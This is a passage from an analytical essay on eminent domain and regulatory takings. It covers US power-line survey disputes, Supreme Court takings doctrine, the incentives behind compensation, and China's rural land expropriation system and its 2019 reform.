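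The owners' losses so far are limited. The order allows only temporary, non-invasive surveys, and Conduit Street's *Federal Judge Grants PSEG Access To Private Land for Power Line Surveys* (2025) notes that PSEG must give at least 24 hours' notice. Owners can sue for any damage and oppose the line before the state commission. But the same reasoning has extended to many more properties. According to the county's *Response in Opposition re Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, PSEG had won three such injunctions before it asked to enter dozens of other properties in another case.

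Dozens of landowners asked the US Supreme Court on 4 November 2026 to review the survey ruling. As of 12 November, the state commission had made no final decision on the line. Its schedule has pushed completion into 2029, at least a year and a half after the date in PSEG's agreement with PJM. The appeals court had treated delay as a serious harm to the company, but the order did not prevent one. The wait might have been even longer without the surveys.

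### When the regulator says no

Pending cases in Pennsylvania show what a hearing can involve. PPL Electric Utilities wants to build a 500-kilovolt line with towers about 200 feet tall through part of Luzerne County where developers are planning data centres. Many residents accepted its terms, but the owners of 30 properties now face eminent domain filings. Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Eminent domain triggers stress, anxiety in hotbed of data center activity* (2026) reports that these cases are before the state's utility commission, and that participants expect its judges to visit the properties. The company's offers include $8,003 for about three-tenths of an acre and $88,483 for seven acres. Several owners said the money meant little to them. A judge who walks the land may learn why, but is unlikely to if the only question is the price per acre.

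A hearing is worth less if a favourable result does not last. Another company, Transource, applied to build a different line in Pennsylvania, and the state commission refused because it found no need for the line. CTPFC (2026), a group that took part in the litigation, notes that a state court affirmed the refusal. Federal courts then allowed the project to proceed. Law360's *High Court Won't Let Pa. AG Enter Grid Project Suit* reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court refused to let Pennsylvania's attorney general join the federal case to contest that outcome.

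To the owners, this looks like a plain failure of accountability, since they had persuaded the body that was supposed to hear them. But Pennsylvania's commission answers to Pennsylvanians, so it might undervalue a line that mostly helps people in other states. Federal judges and grid planners can take a wider view, but voters cannot remove them. None of them answers to everyone the line would affect, and it isn't obvious that any existing body does.

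### Concentrated winners and scattered losers

Public-choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will lobby harder than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. O'Connor relied on a version of it in *Kelo* when she predicted that economic-development takings would tend to benefit those with disproportionate political influence, including large corporations and development firms.

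Suppose a city condemns 20 houses at their market price of $200,000 each and sells the site to a developer for $1 million. The city loses $3 million, or $100 for each of its 30,000 households. The developer gains $2.5 million. Each owner loses $60,000 of subjective value, or $1.2 million in total. The project therefore causes a net loss of $1.7 million. Yet the developer could spend $500,000 on lobbyists and still gain $2 million, while few households would give up an evening opposing it to save $100.

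Thomas Merrill favoured compulsion where a buyer faces a monopoly seller, but he recognised in *The Economics of Public Use* that interest groups have a reason to compete for the government's help in capturing the assembly gain. The money they spend competing is a further cost of the taking and adds nothing to the value of the land.

The example also shows a weakness in critics' use of the theory for condemned owners. The scattered losers are the taxpayers. An owner who stands to lose $60,000 and her home has a strong reason to attend each council meeting, and reporters can photograph her house. Daniel Farber argued in *Public Choice and Just Compensation* (1992) that landowners facing a public project are the kind of small, motivated group that should do well under public-choice theory. Legislatures might well pay them even if the Constitution did not require it.

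Saul Levmore's *Just Compensation and Just Politics* (1990) helps explain why some owners still need protection. A trade association lobbies every year and can exchange support with other groups. Someone whose house stands on a project's route has usually never lobbied and may have nothing to offer a legislator. Levmore therefore saw compensation as most important for people whom the government singles out and who cannot easily protect themselves through ordinary politics.

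The power-line disputes support both views. In Maryland, 117 owners fought the first survey order together, county commissioners joined them, and The Banner reported that at least one sheriff had vowed not to help the company with its surveys. These owners could organise and win official support, though they have lost in court so far. In Georgia, Ansley Brown publicised the threat to her mother's home on Instagram, and a congressman took up the case. The company then settled with her mother on undisclosed terms. This may have been good for her family, but it left the route in place for everyone else. Public attention is also a poor way to allocate protection, because a tenant or an elderly owner who never posts a video may lose just as much.

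### Whether having to pay restrains a government

Economists often treat compensation as a price. If a city has to pay $2 million for a site, it should take the site only when the new use is worth more than that. This reasoning works for a company because its owners keep the profit and bear the loss. A mayor who approves a $2 million purchase for a project worth $1.5 million does not personally lose the $500,000 difference, and may benefit politically from opening the building shortly before an election. Daryl Levinson's *Making Government Pay* (2000) argues that governments respond to political costs and benefits, so a financial cost influences them only if it becomes a political one.

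Having to pay compensation sometimes restrains a condemning authority, because budgets are limited and a council that pays too much for land may have to raise taxes or close a library. But compensation can also make a taking politically easier, because it satisfies the owners who would have fought the taking hardest, and the taxpayers who fund it hardly notice.

The restraint weakens further when another level of government pays. In New London, the state authorised bonds of $5.35 million for planning and $10 million for a park beside the development. Suppose a state grant covers 80% of a $10 million land bill. The city then pays $2 million, so a project worth $4 million to its residents looks like a good deal to the council, even though its total cost may exceed its value to the state as a whole by $6 million.

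Utilities raise a similar problem because they generally recover approved costs from their customers, often with a return on what they invest. A higher price for land may therefore do little to discourage them from taking it. *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports a complaint in which the state's ratepayer advocate tells the federal energy regulator that PJM improperly charges customers for lines that data centres require and that do not benefit those customers. If so, the people who pay for the land neither chose the project nor gain from it. An owner on the route could pay a small part of her own compensation through her electricity bill.

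### Who lives in the areas that cities choose

If officials avoid owners who can cause trouble, takings should fall more heavily on people with little money or influence. Dick Carpenter and John Ross tested this prediction in *Testing O'Connor and Thomas* (2009), whose title refers to the two *Kelo* dissents. They identified 184 areas across the United States that governments had targeted with eminent domain for private development. They then used 2000 census data to compare the residents of each area with those of the surrounding community.

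| | Targeted areas | Surrounding communities |
|---|---|---|
| Residents from ethnic or racial minorities | 58% | 45% |
| Residents in poverty | 25% | 16% |
| Median income | Under $19,000 | Over $23,000 |

The residents of the targeted areas also had less education. These large differences fit Justice Thomas's warning that poor communities would bear most of the losses. They suggest that the harm continued after the urban renewal of the 1950s and 1960s.

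The study is weaker evidence about why cities chose these places. Officials may have expected less resistance there, but poor neighbourhoods also have cheaper land, and blight laws direct redevelopment towards buildings in bad repair. Comparing the targeted areas with equally poor areas that cities left alone would help separate these explanations. Carpenter and Ross both worked for the Institute for Justice, which represents owners in these cases. They studied 184 project areas that had come to notice, not a random sample of all takings. The census figures describe everyone in a targeted area, including people whose homes the government never took.

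Even if no official set out to exploit poor residents, the pattern makes the second and third conditions harder to meet where they matter most. Attending a weekday morning hearing costs an hourly worker a day's pay, and judicial review requires a lawyer, an expense that put owners of cheap property at a disadvantage in Munch's Chicago study.

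## Regulatory takings: when limits on use amount to taking

A government can also remove most of a property's value by restricting its use, without condemning it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to a builder and 10 as pasture. If the council bans building, the owner keeps the deed but loses 90. The council doesn't have to appraise the field or make her an offer, as it would in a condemnation. To be compensated, she has to sue the council herself, in an inverse condemnation claim, and prove that the ban is a regulatory taking, a restriction so severe that the law treats it as a taking.

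### Coal pillars and Grand Central

The leading case is *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922). A coal company had sold the surface of some land in 1878 but kept the right to mine underneath, and the buyer accepted the risk that the ground might sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would make houses subside, and the Mahons sued to protect their home. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that government could hardly go on if it had to pay for every loss of value a law causes. But he added that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking", and he thought this law went too far because it made some of the company's coal commercially impossible to mine.

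Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought a state could forbid a dangerous use without paying compensation. He also thought the court should compare the value of the coal that had to stay in the ground with the value of all the land, rather than treat the coal as a separate property that the law had destroyed.

Holmes did not say how far was too far. The Supreme Court offered a fuller test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of it, which would have brought in at least $3 million a year in rent. The city had made the station a landmark and refused permission. The Court considered three factors: the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule interfered with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. It found no taking. The owner could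 still run a railway station there, as it had for 65 years, and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

The test gives the factors no weights, so owners can seldom predict the result, and they usually lose. Eagle, in *The Supreme Court's Property Rights Cases*, also objects that the Constitution protects property, not expectations, and that the Court has never explained why it prefers the word "expectations".

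### Total losses and physical access

The Court has made two exceptions to this weighing of factors. The first covers a total loss of economic use. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, planning to build houses. Two years later the state banned permanent homes there to protect the coast, and a trial judge found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the state must pay for such a loss unless its property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that an owner who loses 95% of her land's value might get nothing while one who loses 100% is compensated in full.

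The second exception covers physical intrusion. In *Loretto* (1982), the Court required compensation for a law that made a landlord accept cable television equipment on her building, even though the equipment took up very little space. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended this to temporary access. California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held this was a physical taking because it appropriated the growers' right to exclude people. The dissenters thought the state had only regulated that right and would have applied the *Penn Central* factors.

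A small intrusion can therefore require payment while a ban that costs an owner millions does not. As Eagle recounts, the Court defended this pattern in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), writing that all three tests are meant to identify rules equivalent to a direct appropriation, and that losing the right to exclude is a uniquely serious burden. The Court also dropped an older test that asked whether a rule substantially advanced a legitimate purpose. Hawaii had capped the rents that oil companies charged petrol stations, and the lower courts had called this a taking because the cap would not work. The Supreme Court replied that a useless rule may burden an owner no more than a useful one, so whether a restriction is wise does not determine whether the public owes the owner money.

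Owners try to describe their losses as physical takings because those are much easier to prove. Los Angeles barred landlords from evicting tenants who could not pay rent because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Thirteen owners of apartment buildings and their shared management company argued that this ban was a physical taking.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Thomas (2025) dissented with Justice Neil Gorsuch. In a passage quoted by the takings blog inversecondemnation, Thomas wrote that two federal appeals courts treat such bans as physical takings while a third does not.

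The Court declined to hear a similar dispute in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines California Water District's Takings Case* (2026), federal officials had ordered a water district to divert less of the Santa Clara River after reports of harm to endangered steelhead trout. The lower court treated the order as regulation. WLF, which supported the district, says in *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026) that this classification greatly reduces the chance of compensation.

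### Three rules and one field

Suppose the field worth 100 is subject to three new rules over ten years. The first limits houses to two storeys, the second requires the owner to leave half the land open, and the third bans building near a stream. Each lowers the field's value by 30, so it ends up worth 10. The owner's loss can look modest or total, depending on how a court measures it:

| What the court compares | Value before | Loss | Share lost |
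|---|---|---|---|
| Third rule alone, with the original value | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Third rule alone, with the value just before it | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| All three rules, with the original value | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All three rules, counting her adjoining land worth 200 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All three rules, treating the right to build as separate property | 90 | 90 | 100% |

Only the last calculation gives her a claim under *Lucas*. Under the others, she must rely on *Penn Central*, where a loss of 90% would help her considerably and a loss of 30% probably would not.

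The Supreme Court has no settled formula for adding up successive restrictions, and an owner can find it hard to choose when to sue. After the first rule she has lost too little. By the third, the deadline for challenging the first may have passed. If she sells for 40 after the second rule, she has lost 60 and the buyer then loses 30, so nobody has lost 90. (In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Court held that buying land after a restriction took effect does not automatically defeat a claim, but the buyer will have paid less because of it.)

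Owners sometimes win after land-use rules tighten over a long period. Bolado (2026), in *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*, reports that in June the Court left in place a lower court's ruling that a city in the Florida Keys failed to pay landowners properly after increasingly restrictive zoning amounted to a taking.

The outcome depends just as much on what counts as the "whole" property. In *Penn Central*, the Court refused to divide a parcel into separate rights, which would have let the railway claim a total loss of its airspace. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) applied the same reasoning to time. A planning agency had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan, and owners claimed a total loss for that period. The Court replied that the property includes the years after the ban. At a discount rate of 5%, postponing all use of a plot for 32 months reduces its value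 by about 12%, well short of a total loss.

*Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) concerned four siblings who owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River and wanted to sell one. Land-use rules prevented them from selling or developing the lots separately because each had too little buildable land. An appraisal put the lots at $771,000 as two building sites and $698,300 as one, a loss of about 9%. The lot they wanted to sell would have been worth only $40,000 on its own if nobody could build on it. The Court treated the two lots as one property after considering state and local law, the land's physical features and how each lot affected the other's value. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that courts should normally use the property boundaries set by state law.

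Owners who can define their own property can turn almost any restriction into a total loss by claiming only the part it affects. But if courts can merge lots, a family may lose a claim that a stranger who owned only one of the lots would have won. Eagle had earlier proposed accepting the owner's definition only if people trade such units in the relevant market. This test would rule out a claim for the "right to build near the stream" but might well have helped the Murrs.

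### Lowering the price before buying

Restrictions on use also affect how much the government owes if it later condemns the property, because only a lawful use can count as the property's highest and best use. If the council condemns the field after passing its three rules, it might owe only 10. It could then lift the rules and sell the field to a builder for 100.

The better-use argument would look strong in that case only because the council would let the new holder put the land to a use worth ten times as much, after refusing to let the owner do the same. Comparing the present use with a proposed one provides evidence for a transfer only if both holders face the same rules. Otherwise the council has created the difference itself, and it can favour a new holder by changing what the law allows.

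The law gives owners some protection against this. The federal rule that disregards drops in price caused by the project also disregards drops caused by the likelihood of condemnation, though Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for physical deterioration that the owner could reasonably have prevented. Courts can also disregard or strike down zoning that a government adopts to make land cheaper to acquire. In *Riggs v. Township of Long Beach* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court invalidated an ordinance for that reason.

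A government can also depress prices by announcing that it will condemn land and then waiting, since few tenants will sign a lease on a building that the government may demolish. The California Supreme Court held in *Klopping v. City of Whittier* (1972) that owners can recover for losses caused by unreasonable delay or other unreasonable conduct before condemnation.

These rules work best when the restriction and the project are closely linked. If the council adopted its first two restrictions years earlier for ordinary planning reasons, and the third to reduce the price, the owner should receive 40 instead of 10, but she would still bear the first 60 of the loss. A later council can benefit from the low price even though no official planned it, and the owner then has no bad motive to prove.

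### Conditions on building permits

Governments can also obtain land or money from owners by threatening to refuse a permit. The Nollans wanted to replace a small house on the California coast with a larger one. A state commission said the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and agreed to it on the condition that the Nollans let the public walk across their beach. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court found no essential connection between the problem and the condition, because letting people walk along the beach would not help anyone see the ocean from the road.

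*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on the size of the demand. Florence Dolan wanted to enlarge her plumbing shop in Oregon, and the city required her to give up about a tenth of her land for a public greenway and a cycle path. More customers would mean more traffic, so the path had some connection to her plans. But the Court also required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the effect of the development, and the city had not shown that the path would offset the extra traffic. In 2013 the Court applied both tests to demands for money.

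The next dispute was over fees that a legislature sets for everybody. George Sheetz wanted to put a manufactured home on his land in El Dorado County, California, and the county charged him $23,420 for road improvements. The fee came from a schedule, not from an estimate of the traffic his home would cause. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the two tests apply to legislatures as well as officials. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *In Narrow Takings Clause Decision, Justices Do Not Take up Extreme Request* called the ruling "hardly a win" for Sheetz, because the Court did not decide whether his fee was a taking.

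That description fit Sheetz's own case. His lawyer, Hodges (2026), recounts in *Sheetz after Sheetz* that a California court applied the tests in 2025 and upheld the fee, relying on the county's traffic studies and its estimates for each class of development. California's supreme court then removed the opinion's value as precedent. Sheetz petitioned the US Supreme Court again, asking whether the county had to prove proportionality with evidence and whether it could charge homes for the effects of commercial development (SCOTUSblog, *Sheetz v. El Dorado, California*, 2026). The Court refused the petition on 15 June 2026, and its *Order List* (2026) records no dissent.

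The second question is harder. New residents need shops, so a county can reasonably attribute some of the shops' traffic to new homes. But the shops' owners also profit from that traffic, and a homeowner who pays for all of it is subsidising them. This is hard to see in a fee schedule, which averages thousands of properties. Checking each house would be fairer to someone who drives little, but it might cost more than the roads.

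Other owners in the county did better by using a state law that requires regular findings to justify keeping such fees. Hodges reports that the county settled their case by agreeing to refund about $9.5 million collected in 2015 and 2016. Sheetz had sought roughly this sort of accounting under the Constitution.

### When the public should pay

The law professor Frank Michelman proposed a general test in *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967). It compares a measure's net gain with two costs. Settlement costs are the time and money needed to identify the losers, value their losses and pay them, excluding the compensation itself, which only moves money from one person to another. Demoralisation costs arise if the government does not pay. They include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the production lost when other people invest less for fear of the same treatment.

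A government has to bear one of these costs, so it should choose the smaller, and it should drop the measure if even the smaller cost exceeds the gain. Suppose a rule costs one owner 30 and benefits her neighbours by 40, for a net gain of 10:

| Settlement costs | Demoralisation costs | Best decision | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Adopt the rule without paying | 6 |
| 6 | 15 | Adopt the rule and pay | 4 |
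| 12 | 15 | Do not adopt the rule | 0 |

The test helps explain why courts treat physical takings more strictly than limits on use. When a city occupies someone's land, the loser is easy to identify and likely to resent being singled out. A height limit may cost 50,000 owners small and uncertain amounts, so valuing every loss could use up the whole gain from the limit.

However, demoralisation is very hard to measure and depends on what people expect. Owners who have never received compensation may be less upset when they get none, so a government could reduce demoralisation by treating owners badly for long enough.

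Michelman also proposed that refusing compensation is fair if the owner who loses can see that consistently refusing it in such cases exposes people like her to less long-run risk than consistently paying it would. A homeowner who cannot add a third storey also keeps her sunlight, because her neighbours cannot add one either. She may lose a little from one rule and gain from the next, and she avoids the taxes that would fund thousands of small claims. Eagle, who generally favours owners, accepts this reasoning for the French Quarter of New Orleans, where each merchant's historic building is worth more because the neighbours cannot replace theirs with modern fast-food restaurants.

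Burdens are less likely to even out when a rule applies to only a few owners. Justice William Rehnquist noted in his *Penn Central* dissent that New York had singled out 400 landmarks from more than a million buildings. The owner of the field has a similar complaint if all three rules reduce the value of her land and none restricts her neighbours. Pufendorf's objection to making one household pay for the whole town applies here and is a good reason to judge the three rules together.

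In *Takings and the Police Power* (1964), Joseph Sax argued instead that a government should pay when it acts as an enterprise, acquiring resources for its own use, but not when it acts as an arbiter between private parties whose uses conflict. A city that limits the height of buildings around its own airport is acting as an enterprise, because it would otherwise have to buy the airspace. Pennsylvania was acting as an arbiter between the coal company and the homeowners, so on this view Brandeis was right that it did not have to pay.

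Sax's distinction would discourage a government from using regulation to get resources it ought to buy. But it can let a government acting as arbiter ruin one side without paying, and in many measures the government acts as both arbiter and enterprise. A ban on filling a marsh settles a conflict with people downstream who might be flooded, and it also gives the public a free nature reserve. Sax revised the theory in 1971. A council that restricts a field, condemns it cheaply and sells it to a builder is easier to classify. It is not settling a conflict between neighbours, and it gains from the low price, so it should pay as an enterprise.

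### Is the police power exempt?

The police power is a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. It covers zoning as well as ordinary policing. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear three cases about whether a government must pay the owner when it uses this power to seize or destroy property.

Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes two cases in which police damaged private property while pursuing a fugitive. Police in South Bend, Indiana, fired 30 tear gas canisters into Amy Hadley's home while looking for a man who had never been there, because they had wrongly linked him to her internet connection. Hadley estimated the damage at $16,000 or more. In Los Angeles, a fugitive barricaded himself in Carlos Pena's print shop, and Pena said the police caused about $60,000 of damage while trying to get him out.

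The third case came from Chicago, where a driver can lose a car over as few as two unpaid parking tickets. The city sold Ryan O'Donnell's car for its scrap value of $273 because he owed about $524 in tickets. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026), the city does not have to subtract a car's value from the debt or return any surplus.

The federal appeals court that heard the Indiana and Chicago cases holds that the Takings Clause does not cover exercises of the police power. The court that heard Pena's case exempts only necessary police actions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Gorsuch, wrote that she had serious concerns about the Chicago ruling. But she agreed with the refusal because she thought lower courts should consider the disagreement further and that the case was a poor one for resolving it. She had said much the same in 2024 about a Texas home that police damaged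 in a stand-off.

A complete exemption for police-power laws would be hard to reconcile with *Mahon* and *Lucas*, since Pennsylvania and South Carolina were both using that power when they restricted coal mining and beachfront building. It would also let a council ban all use of a field and owe nothing. A narrower exemption for emergencies and dangerous property is easier to defend. Firefighters might hesitate to pull down a house to stop a fire if they had to worry about compensation, and an owner whose property is itself dangerous has a weak claim to payment for losing it.

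Neither reason fits Hadley well. Her house endangered nobody, and paying her afterwards would not have required any officer to hesitate. Under Michelman's test, settling her claim would have required little more than checking repair bills, while leaving her to pay for the damage might worry anyone whose address the police could get wrong.

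## Rural land expropriation in China

American courts can strike down zoning that a city adopts to make land cheaper to condemn. In China, national land law itself kept farmland cheap to expropriate for decades. Villages owned most farmland but could not sell it to builders, so a local government could expropriate a field at a price based on its crops, then sell the right to build there at an urban price. Local governments used this power to build cities and industrial zones quickly, which makes China an important test of the better-use argument.

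### How a field became a building site

Under China's 1982 Constitution, the state owns urban land and village collectives own most rural land. Households farm their plots under contracts, which last 30 years for cultivated land. The *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China*, as revised in 1998, required builders to use state-owned land for everything except villagers' houses, village enterprises and village public facilities.

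A developer who wanted a village's field therefore had to wait for the state to acquire it. Manso (2026), in *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market*, describes the usual sequence:

1. The central government limits how much rural land each province may convert, and the provinces divide their quotas among cities.
2. A local government acquires the land from the collective and pays compensation.
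3. It sells a right to use the land for a fixed term, typically 70 years for housing, 50 for industry and 40 for commerce. The state remains the owner.

China's Constitution allowed expropriation only in the public interest, but this condition excluded very little because a private factory or shopping centre could seldom get village land any other way. The law itself created much of the need for compulsion, since a village could not sell to a developer even if all its members wanted to. The usual economic argument for compulsion, which in the United States is the concern that one owner will refuse to sell, therefore does not apply.

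### Payment for the crop

The 1998 law based compensation on the land's original use. For cultivated land, the collective received six to ten times the land's average annual output value over the previous three years. The law also provided a resettlement subsidy, normally capped at 15 times that value. A province could approve more if the farmers could not otherwise maintain their living standards, but the two payments together could not exceed 30 times that value.

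For a field that produced 2,000 yuan of rice a year, the payment for the land would have been 12,000 to 20,000 yuan, and the maximum total would have been 60,000 yuan. If the local government then sold the site to a developer for 700,000 yuan, the villagers had no claim to a share. A field beside Shanghai and one in a remote province would have had the same range of payments if their crops were worth the same.

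The formula based compensation on the land's existing use, whereas the American rule values land at its highest and best use. It could undervalue even that existing use. According to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, officials usually based payments on cheap crops such as rice and wheat, though a farmer might have been growing more valuable fruit or vegetables.

An American appraiser who took China's land law as given might also have valued the land low, because a highest and best use must be lawful and the villagers could not sell to a builder. The ban on selling was therefore as important as the formula in keeping compensation low.

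### How local budgets came to depend on land

A tax reform in 1994 left local governments responsible for economic growth but with less money to pay for it. In *China's Land Finance by Lan Xiaohuan*, the Fudan University economist explains how revenue from land made up the shortfall. In 1998 employers stopped providing cheap or free housing, which created a large market for homes, and the revised land law gave local governments a monopoly over most building land. From 2002 the central government required open sales for commercial and residential sites. Land-sale revenue equaled 55% of local governments' ordinary budget revenue in 2003 and 68% in 2010.

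Land revenue goes into a separate account, so these percentages don't mean that land supplied 68% of all the money. In 2010, land revenue made up about 40% of the two accounts combined. *Volatility Spillovers in China's Real Estate Crisis* (2026) gives a similar figure for 2020, when land sales and special taxes on property provided 37.6% of local government revenue.

Local governments charged much less for industrial land than for residential land. Factories could choose among many cities, so cities competed for them with cheap land and hoped to recover the money through taxes. Households had less choice about where to live, so a city could restrict the supply of residential land to raise its price. Lan reports that industrial sites made up almost half of the urban land sold, but their average price rose only from 444 yuan per square metre in 2000 to 820 in 2018. Nearly all the revenue came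 from land for homes and shops.

Land-sale revenue also overstates what governments gained. In 2018 they received 6.29 trillion yuan from land sales but spent 6.82 trillion on compensation, demolition, roads, utilities and other costs of preparing sites. By then, many local governments were relying on later growth and taxes to make their land deals profitable. The OECD says acquisition and resettlement costs should be deducted before comparing this revenue with other countries' taxes.

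### What farmers received

Landesa, a land rights organisation, estimated that the government took land from about 4 million rural people a year.

The best-known evidence on payments comes from a survey that Landesa (2012) conducted in mid-2011 with Renmin University of China and Michigan State University. It covered 1,791 farming households in 17 provinces, which together had about three-quarters of China's rural population, and its margin of error was 2.3 percentage points. About 43% of villages had lost land to non-agricultural projects since the late 1990s.

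| Result of the taking | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Farmers received some compensation | 77.5% |
| Farmers were promised compensation but did not receive it | 9.8% |
| Farmers were neither promised nor paid anything | 12.7% |

Average compensation was 18,739 yuan per *mu*, a Chinese unit of about 667 square metres. The authorities resold land for an average of 778,000 yuan per *mu*, more than 40 times as much. Dissatisfied farmers outnumbered satisfied ones by two to one, and 17.8% of takings involved forced evictions.

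The comparison exaggerates the profit on a typical field. Most of the resale prices came from commercial projects, which pay far more for land than factories do, and the local government had to service the land before selling it. But the gap is too large for these problems to account for all of it. The farmers received about 28 yuan per square metre, while even industrial land in Lan's sample of 100 major cities had sold for 444 yuan in 2000. Land in those cities was worth more than land in an average village, but probably not 16 times as much as a field that a city was about to absorb.

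A separate Landesa survey in 191 townships covered programmes that consolidated villagers' house plots or moved villagers to urban areas. It found that 57% of those affected had no land left to farm. Only 22% had gained urban registration, which gives access to many city services, and 14% had urban social security. A worker who quickly found a good factory job might still have been better off. Landesa did not report incomes or employment before and after the move, so its figures are better evidence of how little security these people received than of how many became poorer.

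### Protest and the nail houses

Landesa also cites Chinese researchers who attributed 65% of the country's 187,000 mass conflicts in 2010 to land. *Rural Collective Land Expropriation in China* (2026), a legal study, reports that more than 65% of farmers' petitions concern land and that 73.2% of those concern expropriation. Together, these figures imply that expropriation accounts for nearly half of all farmers' petitions. Petitions are a poor measure of how often takings go wrong because satisfied villagers seldom file them, but they show that farmers' complaints extended beyond a few badly run counties. The same study cites research that found conflicts were most intense in the south and southwest and declined only after 2013.

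The most famous individual dispute happened in a city, Chongqing, where a developer wanted to replace a street of homes and small businesses with a shopping centre. About 280 households left, but Wu Ping and her husband, Yang Wu, held out for more than two years. The builders dug a pit about ten metres deep around their house, leaving it on a pillar of earth. Chinese people call such a building a "nail house" because it sticks up like a nail that can't be hammered down. In March 2007 Yang climbed back into the house and flew the national flag from it, while Wu gave interviews to reporters. The couple reportedly turned down 3.5 million yuan before reaching a settlement, and workers demolished the house that April.

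Publicity probably helped the couple get a settlement, whatever their reasons for refusing. They also had an advantage over farmers because urban owners held individual rights to their buildings. In *New Laws in China Could Protect Individual Land Rights* (2011), Landesa welcomed new national rules that gave urban owners more protection, but the government postponed the rules for rural land.

The World (2016) describes a rural nail house whose owner, a farmer named Luo Baogen, refused to move for a highway because he thought the compensation was inadequate. The government built the highway around the house. A highway serves the public much more clearly than a shopping centre does, but this did not show that the compensation was fair.

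### Did growth justify the takings?

The strongest case for the system is that it helped a poor country build cities and industry before it had a large tax base. Local governments could use the value of future development to fund roads, pipes and power lines. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, cities also used land to attract manufacturers (Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, 2024). Factories employed people leaving farms, and their wages supported other businesses. Lan considers land finance important in funding China's rapid urbanisation and industrialisation, despite its problems. Xia (2026), in *Why China Succeeds*, treats the state's capacity to organise development as the decisive reason for China's rise.

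There is also an argument for withholding some of the gain from villagers. As with hope value in Britain, the community creates much of the extra value of a field beside a growing city. If the owners received the full urban price, some villages would become rich because of their location, while equally poor villages far away would get nothing.

But this argument supports sharing the gain with the public, and much of the gain went elsewhere. The World cites a survey by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet, which found that investors received 40–50% of the added value and local governments 20–30%. That leaves at most 40% for everyone else, including the villages. Corruption probably increased the developers' share. Manso found that after corruption indictments in a prefecture, a level of government below the province, average land prices rose by 6.8% and officials were less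 likely to use a form of sale that makes it easier to exclude rival bidders. Some buyers may therefore have been getting public land at a discount before the indictments.

Rapid national growth doesn't show that each field went to a better use, because conversion can benefit the country as a whole even when planners choose the wrong villages. Fu, Xu and Zhang (2019), in *Land Conversion and Misallocation Across Cities in China*, examined more than 1.5 million land leases from 2007 to 2016 and found that a growing share of conversion took place in less productive cities. Conversion quotas could not be moved freely to the places where building land was most valuable. Lan describes idle or abandoned industrial parks in central and western China, while crowded Shanghai kept about 194,000 hectares of farmland.

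The risk of losing land may also have made farming less productive, since a farmer has little reason to plant an orchard if the county may take the field before the trees bear fruit. Landesa found that households with legally complete land certificates were 76.5% more likely to have made longer-term investments in their land than households with defective ones. The certificates may not explain the whole difference, because better-run villages might have both better certificates and better conditions for investment.

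The villagers also had little power to refuse. The local government proposed the taking, explained how it served the public and collected the revenue, while higher officials approved it. *Rural Collective Land Expropriation in China* argues that this largely administrative process left farmers with little effective outside review. The process therefore lacked a real hearing and an independent court, the forms of accountability that matter most to an owner.

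Paying villagers more would not necessarily have stopped the growth. If a site cost 300,000 yuan to prepare and sold for 700,000, the government could have paid the villagers 100,000 instead of 20,000 and still had 300,000 left. Fairer compensation was harder to fund when a cheap industrial site barely covered its costs. It would have required a higher sale price, more tax or fewer projects, and some of those projects may not have been worth building.

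### The 2019 reform

China changed the rules in the National People's Congress' *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), which took effect in January 2020. The main differences were:

| | 1998 law | 2019 law |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | No list of qualifying projects | A list that includes defence, infrastructure, public services, subsidised housing and large-scale development |
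| Payment for farmland | A multiple of annual output | A published price for each area, revised at least every three years |
| Social insurance | No general duty to provide it | Local governments must fund it for farmers who lose land |
| Consultation | After approval of the taking | Before the application, with at least 30 days' notice |
| Leasing village land to outside builders | Generally prohibited | Allowed on land planned for business use, with two-thirds consent |

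The law allows expropriation for large-scale development inside a city's planned construction area if the provincial government approves, and a new district could easily contain shops and private offices. Landesa's later assessment that the list effectively ruled out taking land for commercial projects such as hotels and shopping malls therefore seems too generous. The category does have limits, because projects must fit several official plans, but officials still decide which projects qualify. The drafters meant to leave land outside planned construction areas for villages to lease themselves.

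The new prices reflect location, supply and demand as well as the land's original use, so a field near Shanghai should bring more than an identical field far from any city. *Rural Collective Land Expropriation in China* points out that provincial authorities still set these prices, which need not match what a developer would pay. The social insurance may be worth more to an elderly farmer than a slightly larger cash payment if the local government funds it properly.

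The government consults members of a rural collective before taking their land, but it still does not need their consent. If most members think the compensation plan breaks the law, the government must hold a hearing and amend the plan as the law requires. Officials should try to sign agreements with all the owners before applying to take the land, but they can proceed if they explain why some have not signed. A village that leases its own land to a business needs the consent of two-thirds of its assembly or representatives, but the state can take the same land without such a vote.

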